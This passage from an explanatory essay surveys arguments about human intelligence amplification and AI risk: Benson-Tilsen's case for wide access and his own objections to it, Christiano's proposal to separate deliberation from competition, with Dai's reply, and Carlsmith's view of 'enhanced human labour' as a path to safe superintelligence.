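4. If everyone has access, the majority gains ability too, and perhaps better moral opinions.
5. So wide access is safer.

He also thinks there is a strong moral reason to share an effective method, and that withholding it would cause justified conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease, which gives the public a legitimate interest in equal access. He expects equal access only after the expensive early stages, and doesn't insist that inventors share a method immediately.

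*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives several objections to its own position. Early users may be unusually reckless, because cautious people will wait. If 5 percent of people are reckless and they are five times as likely as others to be early users, about 21 percent of early users will be reckless. That share would fall back to 5 percent if everyone eventually used amplification, but the early users might do serious harm first. Some parents might choose amplification to enlist their children in a cause, and governments that force it on people might also force them into dangerous research. Hostility towards amplified people could make some of them antisocial.

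The majority might also gain less from amplification than the people it has to restrain. Most adults alive today would get little from methods that work on embryos, so largely unamplified voters and officials would have to regulate the first amplified generation. Benson-Tilsen adds that brainpower speeds up AI research more than regulation, which depends on explaining, negotiating and giving people time to change their minds. Past some threshold, researchers might escape control, as tax evaders sometimes do.

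His argument for wide access is strongest when a majority can stop a harmful act or repair the damage. It is weak if one person could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because wide access gives more people the means to cause one. Limiting access to a chosen team avoids this problem but concentrates power, and a mistake in choosing the team's members could affect everyone.

How much control a government has over who is amplified may depend largely on the method. It could probably keep the first emulations within one closely supervised project, but it would struggle to stop parents from travelling abroad for embryo selection. For embryo selection, it could allow wide access to modest gains and still be very selective about who works on the most dangerous technology.

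### Separating deliberation from competition

Even well-chosen people may change if they have to compete. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that competition pushes people to become whoever can win and to adopt whatever ideas spread best, while deliberation lets them become who they want to be. He would like to separate deliberation from competition so that the need to win doesn't decide what people end up valuing.

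One way is to stop competing until everyone has thought things through, but this would mean halting war and any economic growth that could give someone an advantage. Another is to compete now and deliberate later, but years of competition would change the people who were going to deliberate. Christiano proposes letting trustworthy AIs earn money for people and protect them while they decide what they want. He thinks people should make themselves much more intelligent only slowly, even if they could do it quickly. The moral changes he trusts most come from many people talking, gradually revising their norms and raising new generations.

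Without trustworthy AIs, amplified people might take over part of this role. A small team could handle urgent technical dangers while everyone else deliberated at an ordinary pace. The team would still be hard to trust, because its members would be competing too and could influence the deliberation.

Christiano's version also has difficulties with persuasion and bargaining. People need to talk in order to deliberate, and they can manipulate each other by talking. As for bargaining, Alice and Bob might agree to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will end up with more power. But if they deliberate slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement and no longer need one.

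Dai objects that competition may have kept human thinking fairly sensible. Societies with better ways of reasoning often prospered or conquered others, and without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions. He guesses that poor deliberation will reduce the future's potential value by more than half, whereas Christiano guesses about 20 percent. Christiano accepts that competition provides a useful check, but he thinks a careful person could imitate it by asking which of her choices would cause her to lose, and whether she still endorses them. He suggests that states might also keep competing in harmless ways, such as by trying to be better places to live.

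### Carlsmith's path through enhanced human labour

Carlsmith uses the term "enhanced human labor" for work by people whose abilities have risen but whose motives are still human. The approach is useful partly because it preserves human motives, so he classes an emulation that doesn't preserve them as AI. Even an accurate emulation would have to keep its humanlike motives over time.

He compares this with two other ways of making superintelligence safe. Ordinary people could solve the problem themselves or first build AIs that do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. If neither works, he thinks people could refrain from building superintelligence or try to amplify humans. Anyone who expects these AIs to fail would need to explain why amplified humans would succeed. One possible answer is that amplified humans might have better ideas than any expert, as well as more time.

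The biological methods would take a long time to develop and would produce people who still think at roughly human speed, so these methods would require a long pause in AI development. Emulations could work faster and in many copies, and AI might help to create them sooner, but Carlsmith expects that even emulation would usually require considerable restraint. He supports cautious, ethical work on amplification but thinks it unwise to depend on it.

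He also doubts that human motives will always be easier to get right than an AI's. Developers deliberately shape an AI's motives during training, whereas an emulation's motives mostly come from the person it copies. If engineers become good enough at shaping motives, building an AI with suitable ones could be easier than producing an emulation with them.
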